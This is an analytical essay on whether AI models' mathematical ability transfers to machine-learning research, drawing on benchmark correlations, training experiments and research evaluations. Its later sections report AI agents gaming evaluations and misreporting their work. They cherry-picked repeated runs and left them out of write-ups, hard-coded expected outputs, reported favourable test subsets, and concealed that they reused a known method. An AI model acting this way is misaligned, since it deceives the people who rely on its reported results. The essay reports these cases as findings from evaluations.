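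Correlations between real scores weaken less than in this example when the trend over time is removed. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark, equivalent to correlations of 0.69 to 0.85, so the invented 0.8 is realistic. After Krakauer removed the trend, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share fell only from 90% to 77%. The raw correlations were higher than Epoch's, so more of the correlation remained.

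After the adjustment, school arithmetic (GSM8K) correlated most strongly with writing short programs (HumanEval), at 0.90. Competition mathematics (MATH), the other mathematics benchmark in that set, correlated most strongly with graduate-level science questions, at 0.86. School arithmetic and the science questions had the weakest correlation, at 0.47. Anyone forecasting research ability should therefore ask which kind of mathematics a model is good at. These are old tests, though, and current models score close to the maximum on most of them.

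In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) used a larger and more recent table, with scores as of July 2026 on twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the true effect of release date could be zero or about twice the estimate.

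Zhu's table contains no mathematics benchmark. The nearest substitute is CritPt, a set of frontier physics problems. Zhu split the date-adjusted scores into three factors, but the split is tentative because parallel analysis supported only one. One factor reflected mainly CritPt and another mainly agentic tests, and the two correlated at 0.67. If the split holds, performance on hard theoretical problems is strongly linked to performance on long practical tasks among models of the same age.

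In the same study, Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from the other eleven benchmarks. A general score, the plain average of those eleven, explained 77% of the variance in held-out scores, compared with 46% for release timing and size alone. Using three factors instead of the average raised the figure to 81%. The eleven included the other work benchmarks, so predicting work scores from academic tests alone would probably be harder.

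Model size also helps explain why models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the average rank correlation among 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for scale.

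In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) separated general from specific ability in more than 4,000 openly available models. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the question's benchmark. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, and this relationship was very stable (reliability 0.97 out of 1). The same increase raised the factor specific to competition mathematics by only 0.13 units (reliability 0.18). That factor depended much more consistently on how developers had tuned a model after its initial training. Larger models thus seem to be better at mathematics mainly because they are more capable in general, while any further advantage comes from choices about training. This looks like a mixture of Burnham's two worlds.

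If a general ability exists and has improved over time, adjusting for date removes part of what the correlation is meant to detect, and so does adjusting for size. The adjusted correlations should therefore not be treated as the true ones. The raw correlation is better for predicting whether next year's models, which will be stronger at mathematics, will also be stronger at research, while the adjusted one is more useful for choosing between two current models for laboratory work.

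### Is the general factor weakening?

The first principal component explained 92% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers stopped following a single recipe of larger models and more data. The models within each group were released close together, so age cannot explain much of the difference.

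Seven models are too few to establish this. First-component shares of 92% and 77% imply average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.1 to 0.95. An average over ten pairs of tests is more precise, but all ten come from the same seven models. Correlations can also fall when the underlying abilities are as closely linked as before, because the differences between models shrink towards the level of noise as they approach full marks on a test. From September 2024 onwards, Krakauer had only four models with the necessary scores. No second factor passed parallel analysis in any period with enough data to run it.

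Krakauer also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively with each other once the first component is subtracted. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself, though Krakauer interprets it as a trade-off between skills. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, the remainders add up to about zero for each model, so their average correlation has to be about −0.25, which is close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

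Later and larger samples still show a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. In Zhu's data from July 2026, the first component explained 79%. These figures can't be used to infer a trend, because the models and tests differ. Even within Zhu's study, counting each model once instead of once per setting raised the main factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%, a change as large as the decline Krakauer reports. Hardy and colleagues did not test for change over time. The general factor may be weakening, but nobody has yet shown this by running the same tests on enough models.

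### Mathematics and long practical work on separate axes

A single scale leaves out some information about a model's abilities. A four-axis extension of Epoch's index, fitted in September 2026, gives each model four abilities and replaces the single ability in the item response curve with their weighted sum. Each benchmark has its own weights, and strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

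FrontierMath fell on an axis of scientific knowledge and reasoning, along with biology and chemistry questions. Long practical tasks had a separate axis, defined partly by the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects. The other two axes covered abstract puzzles and older question-answering tests. The table also included groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The best models had probably passed every human group on the science axis, but on practical work they were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist. The same gap appears between the autumn's theorems and the results on machine-learning research.

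The four axes predicted held-out scores far better than a single axis did. Some of that improvement may come from including people, who find abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. That contrast is not evidence that models differ much from one another.

The axes also rest on little data. Only 6% of the table's cells contained a score, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes without further assumptions. The runs agreed only after the modellers required experts to be at least as good as less skilled people on every ability, and added a mild preference for each release to be better than its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The preference makes the model a poor test of whether abilities rise together, because it builds in some improvement over time.

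Separate axes can still be strongly correlated. Height and weight are different quantities, yet tall people tend to be heavier. But the four-axis model gives a reason not to infer research ability directly from a FrontierMath score, since tests of mathematics and tests of research appear to draw on different mixtures of skills.

### Formal proof and machine-learning research

No study appears to have correlated scores on formal theorem proving with scores on machine-learning research while controlling for release date or computing power. Existing comparisons each cover only part of the question. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.80 between a research benchmark and a general index, but it compared only four models. With so few, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance one time in six.

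*FormalML* (2025) tested AI provers on mathematics closer to AI research. The problems were steps of formal proofs from machine-learning theory, such as the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random values is likely to stray from its expected value. The provers ranked differently than they had on miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems. Some that had done very well on miniF2F solved fewer than half of the new problems even with 32 attempts at each, probably because developers had fitted them too closely to competition mathematics. Today's provers are much stronger, but the result suggests that one formal benchmark is not a reliable measure of formal mathematics in general, let alone of research.

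The missing study would be hard to do. Many models with published Lean scores are specialised provers that cannot run experiments, while developers of general models often report no score for formal proof. Testing a research agent is also expensive. Researchers would need about 125 models with both scores to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.25 at the 5% significance level, or about 30 models for a partial correlation of 0.5. Near-copies of the same model would add less information than independent models, so a sample containing them would need to be larger.

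## Experiments that train models on mathematics and test them elsewhere

Even if the models that do best at mathematics also do best at research, learning mathematics may not be what helped them. To test this more directly, several groups trained a model further on mathematics alone and compared its scores on other tests before and after. Some scores outside mathematics rose, but by less than the published summaries suggest, and the result depends heavily on how the model was trained.

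### Two ways to teach the same questions

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues first tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, many of which had become worse at tasks such as following instructions. But the models also differed in size, data and design, so the training method might not have caused this difference.

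Huan and colleagues trained three copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics questions. They fine-tuned two copies on a larger model's solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. One copy learned from solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, with long reasoning, and the other from solutions written in its "non-thinking" mode. The third copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

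| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning (thinking) | Fine-tuning (non-thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 32.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
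| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

The programming scores matter most for AI research, and they differ most clearly between the two training methods. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the LiveCodeBench score from 29.7 to 40.6, while fine-tuning on the same questions lowered it to 21.9 or 23.5.

The experiment is good evidence that the training method matters. But no copy received the same amount of training on something other than mathematics, so reinforcement learning on any subject might have produced the gain in programming.

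### One planning test behind most of the transfer

Huan and colleagues summarise their results in a Transferability Index. The relative gain on a test is the change in score divided by the old score. Averaging this over a group of tests gives ΔR, and the index is:

Transferability Index = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 100% means that scores elsewhere rose by the same proportion as scores in mathematics. A negative index means that mathematics scores rose while the other scores fell on average.

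The model trained with reinforcement learning improved by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21% on the four mathematics tests, an average of 176%. On the other reasoning tests it improved by 35% (GPQA), 37% (LiveCodeBench), 511% (ACPBench) and 7% (HeadQA), an average of 148%. The index is 148/176, or about 84%. Without ACPBench, the average gain on the other reasoning tests is 26%, and the index falls to 15%. For the copy trained on thinking-mode solutions, the index is 86% with ACPBench and slightly below zero without it.

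These figures differ from those in the 2025 paper, which gives 79.6% for reinforcement learning and 68.6% for thinking-mode fine-tuning. The 68.6% matches the fine-tuned model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. The paper also gives the reinforcement-learning model's average on the other reasoning tests as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.

The ACPBench result probably has little to do with mathematics. All three copies rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 69, including the non-thinking copy, which had barely improved at mathematics. That copy's index is 741.5% because the formula divides by its small improvement in mathematics. Most likely, the original model often failed to answer in the format the scoring program expected, and each of the three kinds of training fixed this. Something similar may have happened on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering on which the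 original model scored 10.0. The reinforcement-learning model's index for tests that need little reasoning falls from 29% to 5% when CoQA is excluded.

Percentage points are a useful check on this result because relative gains give a lot of weight to any test with a low starting score. Leaving out ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised scores by 26.2 points in mathematics and 9.5 points on the other reasoning tests, a ratio of 36%. Thinking-mode fine-tuning raised them by 22.1 and 0.9 points respectively, a ratio of 4%. Reinforcement learning transfers more on either measure, but the transfer is somewhere between a sixth and a third of the gain in mathematics, rather than four-fifths.

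### How much each method changes the model

Fine-tuning may do more damage because it changes the model more. To test this, Huan and colleagues compared each model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word, before and after training. They reduced the hidden states to two dimensions with principal component analysis and measured how far the centre moved. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and about 20 after fine-tuning.

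This measure does not explain the results on non-reasoning tests, though. On those tests, the centre moved almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as after thinking-mode fine-tuning (38.2). Yet the average score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 after reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 after fine-tuning.

The difference is clearer in the models' outputs. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If these probabilities are q before training and p after it, the KL divergence is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the trained model favours tokens to which the original gave a low probability. On instruction-following prompts, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after non-thinking fine-tuning. In one example, the researchers asked the models for a resignation email. Training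 had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reinforcement-learning model's answer and 158 in a fine-tuned model's, many of them words like "Wait" and "Hmm". Longer answers have more tokens to change, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but the fine-tuned model had clearly learned to deliberate over a request that didn't need it.

Reinforcement learning changes the outputs less because it trains the model on its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy training. Fine-tuning on someone else's solutions is off-policy, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that it can make a model overfit a narrow style. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* concludes that on-policy training is the key to transfer, with or without reinforcement learning.

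Related work within mathematics supports the same conclusion. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to give shorter answers by imitating its own short, correct ones. The model's accuracy held up when the researchers kept collecting answers from its current version, but fell substantially when they collected answers in large batches, so that most came from an older version.

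Even so, off-policy fine-tuning does not always do harm. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* tested LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems with long, self-correcting solutions. LIMO beat the model it started from on all six general tests. Its score rose from 26.4 to 44.5 on logic puzzles and from 87.2 to 88.4 on the programming test HumanEval. Its other skills may have stayed intact because the starting model could already follow instructions and because LIMO was trained on fewer than a fiftieth as many examples as Huan's models.

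Solution length mattered a great deal. The same study took another model's training questions, which were mostly mathematical, and had the solutions rewritten to be much shorter. The model trained on long solutions scored higher on all six general tests than the one trained on short solutions, which did worse than the original model on five of them. Part of what carries over is therefore a habit of thinking for longer. LIMO's answers became four times as long on logic puzzles but only a third longer on HumanEval, where its score barely changed.

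Older training methods did worse. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on either of two datasets of mathematics problems with short solutions lowered its scores on six of eight general tests, compared with the same model trained only on general conversation. Extended training on mathematical text, before any fine-tuning, raised six of the eight scores for one model and four for another.

Reinforcement learning may be better at preserving other skills than at improving them. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also trained models only on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning damaged other abilities less than fine-tuning did, but produced only limited gains outside mathematics.

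### When mathematics training lowers coding scores

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, also used reinforcement learning, but their result for programming was nearly the opposite of Huan's. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 10,000 problems from CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's average on logic puzzles rose from 9.1 to 21.1, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5 to 29.6.

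The starting model explains some of this. When Li and colleagues gave the same training to the "instruct" version, which had already been trained to follow instructions, its programming average fell only from 72.9 to 70.5. But after training on DeepScaleR, a more varied set of mathematics problems, both versions lost about seven points.

The form of the answers probably accounts for more. After training on DeepScaleR, the base model rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on HumanEval and fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on MBPP. Both tests involve writing short Python programs, and the model is unlikely to have become both much better and much worse at this. The prompts differed in format, though, since the MBPP prompt included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompt had none.

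Li and colleagues also showed how much the template, the standard text around each question, can affect a score. They trained the base model on logic puzzles and tested it on MBPP with three templates. It scored 51.8 with the template it had seen in training, 64.4 with another and 3.0 with a plain one. They did not run this comparison on the CountDown model, so it is unclear how much of the drop in its score was a real loss of skill.

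A difference in rewards is less likely to explain why the two studies disagree, because both rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. But such a reward does not protect the model's programming ability. A model trained on CountDown earns the reward by producing one kind of arithmetic expression, and the reward does not fall if the model forgets how to lay out a program. Varied mathematics problems require varied answers, which may be why training on DeepScaleR damaged the base model less than training on CountDown did.

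Results for other models are just as mixed. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 32-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 79.8 to 91.4 but left a 7-billion-parameter model's score almost unchanged. A third model, already specialised in mathematics, had its score rise from 64.0 to 67.1 with reinforcement learning alone, but fall to 50.6 with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Larger models may gain more, but one comparison is not enough to establish this.

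A developer can avoid the damage by training on other tasks as well. When Li and colleagues trained the base model on mathematics and programming together, its programming average reached 75.1, slightly above the 74.0 from programming alone. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) found that mixing general material back into training with verifiable rewards preserved the general abilities of two small models. AI companies train their models on many subjects at once, so those models are unlikely to collapse as the one in the CountDown experiment did. The more relevant question for these companies is whether mathematics adds anything that other training would not.

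### Mathematics compared with other subjects

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, made that comparison. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, and tested every copy on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
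|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Of the four subjects, mathematics improved science scores the least. Training on it raised the model's score on GPQA, the science test, from 10.7% to 19.6%, but even this gain is doubtful. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, which is higher than both results. The model may simply have learned to give more answers that the scoring program could read.

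On the mathematics test, by contrast, training on any subject produced at least 70% of the gain from training on mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training and that reinforcement learning on almost any subject brought out what it had learned. If so, mathematics improves easily after training on other subjects but does little to improve them, which would weaken the case for using proofs to develop research ability.

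The order of subjects matters too. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but only 25.4% after further training on mathematics. When mathematics came first, the final science score was 40.8%. Training on mathematics seems to improve science scores slightly when done before science training and lower them when done after, at least for a model this small.

Liu, Nathani and colleagues (2026), in *WildSci*, found no benefit for science from training on mathematics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, which raised its mathematics score from 55.5 to 58.9 but lowered its average on three science tests from 24.5 to 22.3. Training on science questions instead raised the science average to 30.7 and the mathematics score to 57.0. This is weak evidence against transfer, because a gain of 3.4 points in mathematics is little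 improvement to transfer, and because the model scored at about chance on one of the science tests before training. The result agrees with Yang's finding that training on science helps mathematics more than training on mathematics helps science.

A teacher model can also make the subject of the training data look more important than it is. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model guides it. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that students improved at mathematics even when they practised only on programming or science questions, and that the choice of teacher affected the results more than the subject of the questions. Researchers who fine-tune a model on a stronger model's proofs could therefore credit the proofs with skills that came from the stronger model.

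Transfer seems to depend more on how similar the training and test tasks are than on whether the training is mathematical. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu et al. (2026) compared many published models with the versions they started from, and also trained models on single subjects by reinforcement learning. Both approaches showed large gains on similar tasks, but the gains carried over inconsistently and could vanish when a task called for a different pattern of reasoning. Similarly, Goudarzi and colleagues found that, within mathematics, a shared solution method helped more than a shared topic in all 40 comparisons between models and target problems.

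### From test questions to research

All of these tests differ greatly from machine-learning research. GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions. LiveCodeBench requires programs that someone else has specified and written tests for, which is a tidy version of one part of a researcher's work. None of the tests required a model to choose a question, manage a limited number of experiments or decide whether a small improvement was real. A model could gain ten points on LiveCodeBench and still be no better at noticing a mistake in its training data.

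The models are also small by current standards (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), and several started as base models that had never been trained to answer questions in a set format. Much of their improvement came from learning to do so. Today's leading models can already do this and have been trained on mathematics, programming and long tasks together, so they have less to gain from the same training. However, a larger model may be better at recognising when a method from one field applies in another.

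These experiments also provide little evidence about formal mathematics. The reinforcement-learning experiments rewarded models for correct final answers in mathematics, not for complete proofs. Training with Lean's checks could teach models more, because a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out can produce a correct answer but not a valid proof. But Lean proofs follow a strict format, and a model trained to write nothing else might lose other skills, as the CountDown model seems to have done.

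### An experiment on formal proof and research

A direct test would start with one capable open model and train several copies of it:

| Training | What a comparison with the formal-proof copy would show |
|---|---|
| Formal proofs in Lean, with a reward when Lean accepts the proof | |
| Ordinary mathematics problems, with a reward for the right answer | Whether checking every step makes a difference |
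| Programming tasks, with a reward for passing tests | Whether proofs are better preparation for research than programming is |
| Logic puzzles, with a reward for the right solution | Whether mathematics has any advantage over other checkable reasoning |
| No further training | The total effect of the proofs and the extra training |

The starting model should already follow instructions and use software well enough to complete some research tasks. Otherwise the experiment might only measure whether training taught it to answer in the right form. All the trained copies should spend the same small share of their training on general tasks, so that none loses the ability to use a computer. No copy should be trained on a stronger model's solutions, because those can contribute a lot to its improvement.

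Giving each copy the same amount of computing power is necessary, but it doesn't make the comparison fair by itself. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail or all succeed. If a model makes 16 attempts at each Lean theorem and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, only 15% of the theorems will produce any success to learn from (1 − 0.99¹⁶). If it makes 16 attempts at each puzzle and each has a 20% chance, it will learn from 97% of the puzzles. The copy trained on puzzles would therefore get more than six times as many useful problems from the same number of attempts. The researchers should choose problems of similar difficulty for the starting model, and include the computing power used to run Lean and the programming tests in each copy's total.

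Before comparing research scores, the experimenters should check that each copy has improved at what it practised. If the formal-proof copy is no better at proving new theorems, they can't tell from its research score whether that skill carries over. They should also record how often each copy gives an answer in a usable form, as Liu and colleagues did when training on science questions. In that experiment, 89% of answers were usable after five training steps and about 95% after 20, while accuracy kept rising, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than the format.

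The main outcome should be how much each copy improves on a standard method in machine-learning research tasks, such as the 140 in MLS-Bench. Smaller tests could then show which research skills had changed. For example, the researchers could plant an error in a data-loading program, or give the model results from several noisy runs and ask whether a new method really works.

The experiment would need many training runs, because repeating the same training can produce models of different quality. Suppose research scores range from 0 to 100, and scores from repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each model attempts all 140 tasks four times, and single attempts have a standard deviation of 30 points. Five training runs for each kind of training would then give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 5 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take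 about 23 runs of each kind. Attempting every task 16 times instead of four would still leave about 19 runs of each kind, since most of the variation comes from training. These standard deviations are invented, but a pilot study could measure them.

Testing the copies at several points during training would show whether the benefit levels off. If it did, an AI company could get most of the benefit from a small amount of formal mathematics, and further progress in theorem proving would do little for its models' research ability.

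If the formal-proof copy beat the untrained one but only equalled the puzzle copy, the improvement would come from reinforcement learning in general, not from mathematics. If it beat the puzzle copy but did worse than the programming copy, proofs would help with research, but a company that wanted to automate research would do better to use the same computing power to train on programming. A leading model may already have learned from programming a skill that proofs can teach to a model trained on little else. To support a decision about a leading model, researchers would therefore also have to repeat the comparison inside a full training mixture, replacing the formal proofs with an equal amount of other work.

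## How strong mathematical models perform on machine-learning research

Until someone trains matched copies of a model on proofs and on other work, the most direct evidence comes from models already strong at mathematics. In 2026 several groups gave such models machine-learning research tasks. The models could usually improve a system when they had a fixed score to raise and a modest baseline to start from. They were much worse at inventing methods, and they often overstated their results.

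### Inventing a training method

In an evaluation called InnovationEval, Owen and Bye gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a problem that human researchers had recently solved. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, equal to 125 days on a single chip, to develop a new technique for post-training, the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. The technique had to beat a strong existing method, and Owen and Bye compared its gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the method in the human researchers' paper. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access.

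This task covers most of a research project. Given only the question, the models had to come up with ideas, implement them, interpret the results and decide when to stop.

SDPO trains a model on its own mistakes. Suppose the model writes a program that fails with an error message because a loop ran one step past the end of a list. GRPO would use only the fact that the attempt failed, and would make the whole program less likely. SDPO gives the model the error message and recomputes the probability of each token in the attempt. Most of these probabilities barely change, but that of the faulty `n + 1` might fall from 0.7 to 0.1. Training then moves the model's original probabilities towards the new ones, so the correction is concentrated on the token that caused the failure. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can also learn from a problem on which every attempt fails.

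GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to matching SDPO, measured by the share of SDPO's gain over the existing method that Sol's technique achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60 (invented figures), a technique that scored 53.5 would have 35% of the gain. On a generous reading, Sol's technique reached 35%, but it made training much slower, so a developer with a fixed amount of time would gain less from it. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and left out gains that did not come from the technique, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol could see, so it is weak evidence of invention. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

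### Inflated results

When they stopped making progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. With the invented scores above, that equals 15% of SDPO's gain. Both models recognised the problem in their logs but carried on. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it gave the repeated runs little attention in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

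Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, a person has to check everything the models report, which removes part of the benefit of using them.

METR (2026) had already met this problem when it tested Sol before the model's release, under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published account. METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, meaning how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours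 if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that Sol does not make fully automated AI research possible.

Cheating of this kind matters less in formal mathematics, because a skipped step in a Lean proof is easy to detect. In machine-learning research, a model can rerun an experiment until the score looks good. The final score is real but meaningless, and a reader can discover this only by checking the logs.

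### Failing with the answer in hand

New models released before Owen and Bye published had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the evaluation by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched for "SDPO" in the code it had been given but did not mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. The change it then presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

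Neither model matched the original result, even when Fable 5 was given the text of the paper, so the models lacked more than the idea. When a new method fails its first trial, a researcher has to work out whether the idea or the code is wrong. Fable 5.1 dropped an idea that was known to work. Eric Jang saw the opposite mistake in the Go experiment, where the AI kept pursuing dead ends. In both cases the AI misjudged whether to continue, and practice with a proof assistant probably does little to correct that.

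### The same two models and a theorem about groups

Sol and Fable have also proved that some groups are not sofic, a theorem that experts had sought for years. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if reshufflings of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had proved the theorem, as one of ten new results with proofs in Lean. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Sol and Fable proved it soon afterwards in their ordinary chat interfaces.

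A model can therefore prove a research-level theorem and still fail to invent a useful training method. This counts against the strongest version of the ability claim, that mathematical skill is sufficient for research. However, the same models might have done even worse at research with less mathematical skill.

The mathematician Andreas Thom's account suggests one reason for the difference. Thom (2026) explains in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that OpenAI's proof depends on a theorem he and Gábor Kun published in 2019. Specialists had thought other approaches more promising. Thom calls the model's use of the theorem really clever, but adds that this crucial step needed no new techniques. Sol's approach in InnovationEval also relied on published methods. A new combination of known results settles a mathematical question if the proof is valid, but a new combination of known machine-learning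 methods is only worth having if it beats the best method already in use, and most do not.

It is also uncertain how far the model found this route by itself. Thom had discussed the same techniques at length with ChatGPT in the preceding months, and asked OpenAI whether those conversations had been in the training data or accessible to the model as it worked. OpenAI said they had not. Thom considers this answer misleading, because OpenAI gave no evidence for it and later said in another case that it could not rule out having trained on data derived from users. Thom also notes that the techniques were public, so the model's use of them does not show that it learned them from him.

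### How far the contrast can be trusted

The successes in mathematics are selected from a larger number of attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom thezvi quotes, said that the company had tried other major problems without success, and Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many. Sol and Fable also had an advantage that Astra lacked, because the answer and the proof were already public when they tried the problem.

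InnovationEval, on the other hand, consists so far of one task and a few runs, and Owen and Bye reported the result even though the models failed. OpenAI's October solutions covered about 9% of the mathematical problems it had posed. If a model had the same chance of success on a research task, it would fail about 91% of the time. One failure by each of two models is therefore compatible with equal skill in both fields.

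The human result also reflects selection, since SDPO's inventors published it because it worked. Most human researchers given the same problem and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably also fail to match it. The fairest comparison would give people and models the same set of problems and count every attempt.

The failures are harder to explain away when the models had the paper. Luck matters much less once the idea is known, and a competent human engineer should be able to reproduce most of a published gain.

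### Raising a published score

Models do better when they only have to improve an existing system. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AGENT4SCI, a set of 20 benchmarks for machine learning in science, such as forecasting carbon levels or designing RNA. For each benchmark, an agent gets the paper, the code, the data and the best published model, and has 12 hours on eight chips to raise the score. The researchers then test the agent's model on unseen data. This tests coding and experimentation, but it tests the ability to choose a research question only slightly, because someone else has already picked the single score to improve.

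At least one of the four agents beat the best published result on every benchmark. The average improvement was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for OpenAI's Codex, which ran on GPT-5.4. Zhong and colleagues warn against treating these averages as a ranking, because results vary from run to run. A few large gains also dominate the averages. Opus improved one benchmark by 64.4% and another by 46.4%, and without these two its average would be 5.4%. On three benchmarks, the best gain from any of the four agents was 1.5% or less, which may be partly luck because it is the highest of four results.

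Most of the gains came from standard engineering rather than new ideas. Opus improved results on a set of Mars images by 46.4% by replacing the program that finds cone-shaped hills with a better-known type of program. Its largest gain, in a model of electrical grids, came from adding a form of the test's own error measure to what the model was trained to minimise and changing two training settings. All three agents whose logs the researchers analysed most often tuned such settings, and they rarely made changes that drew on the science of the problem. Instructions that prompted the agents to generate ideas, manage their experiments and review their progress raised Opus's average to 20.1% and Codex's to 8.1%, so part of the weakness lay in how the agents worked rather than in what they knew.

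The agents also needed supervision. In a pilot study with the original code, before it was cleaned up, they gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting scores on a favourable part of the test or writing the expected outputs into the program. Zhong and colleagues found no such cases once a separate agent ran the final test and another inspected the logs.

### Beating the best human method

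*MLS-Bench* comes closer to testing invention. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent may change only one component of a system, such as the optimiser. It may not alter the test or enlarge the model beyond a set limit. The agent receives the code for at least three human methods, including the best one the researchers could reproduce. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50.

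The score for a task is the geometric mean of the scores in at least three settings, which penalises a method that works in only some of them. A method that scores 50, 50 and 20 gets 37, compared with an ordinary average of 40. The best human methods average 42.6 overall, because different methods often win in different settings.

The agents could test up to three versions of their method. The table gives the scores of their first and final versions, for all tasks and for the 13 tasks in "Optimization & Theory", the area closest to mathematics:

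| | All tasks, first | All tasks, final | Optimization & Theory, first | Optimization & Theory, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human method | 42.6 | 42.6 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 50.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 | 32.4 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 29.9 |

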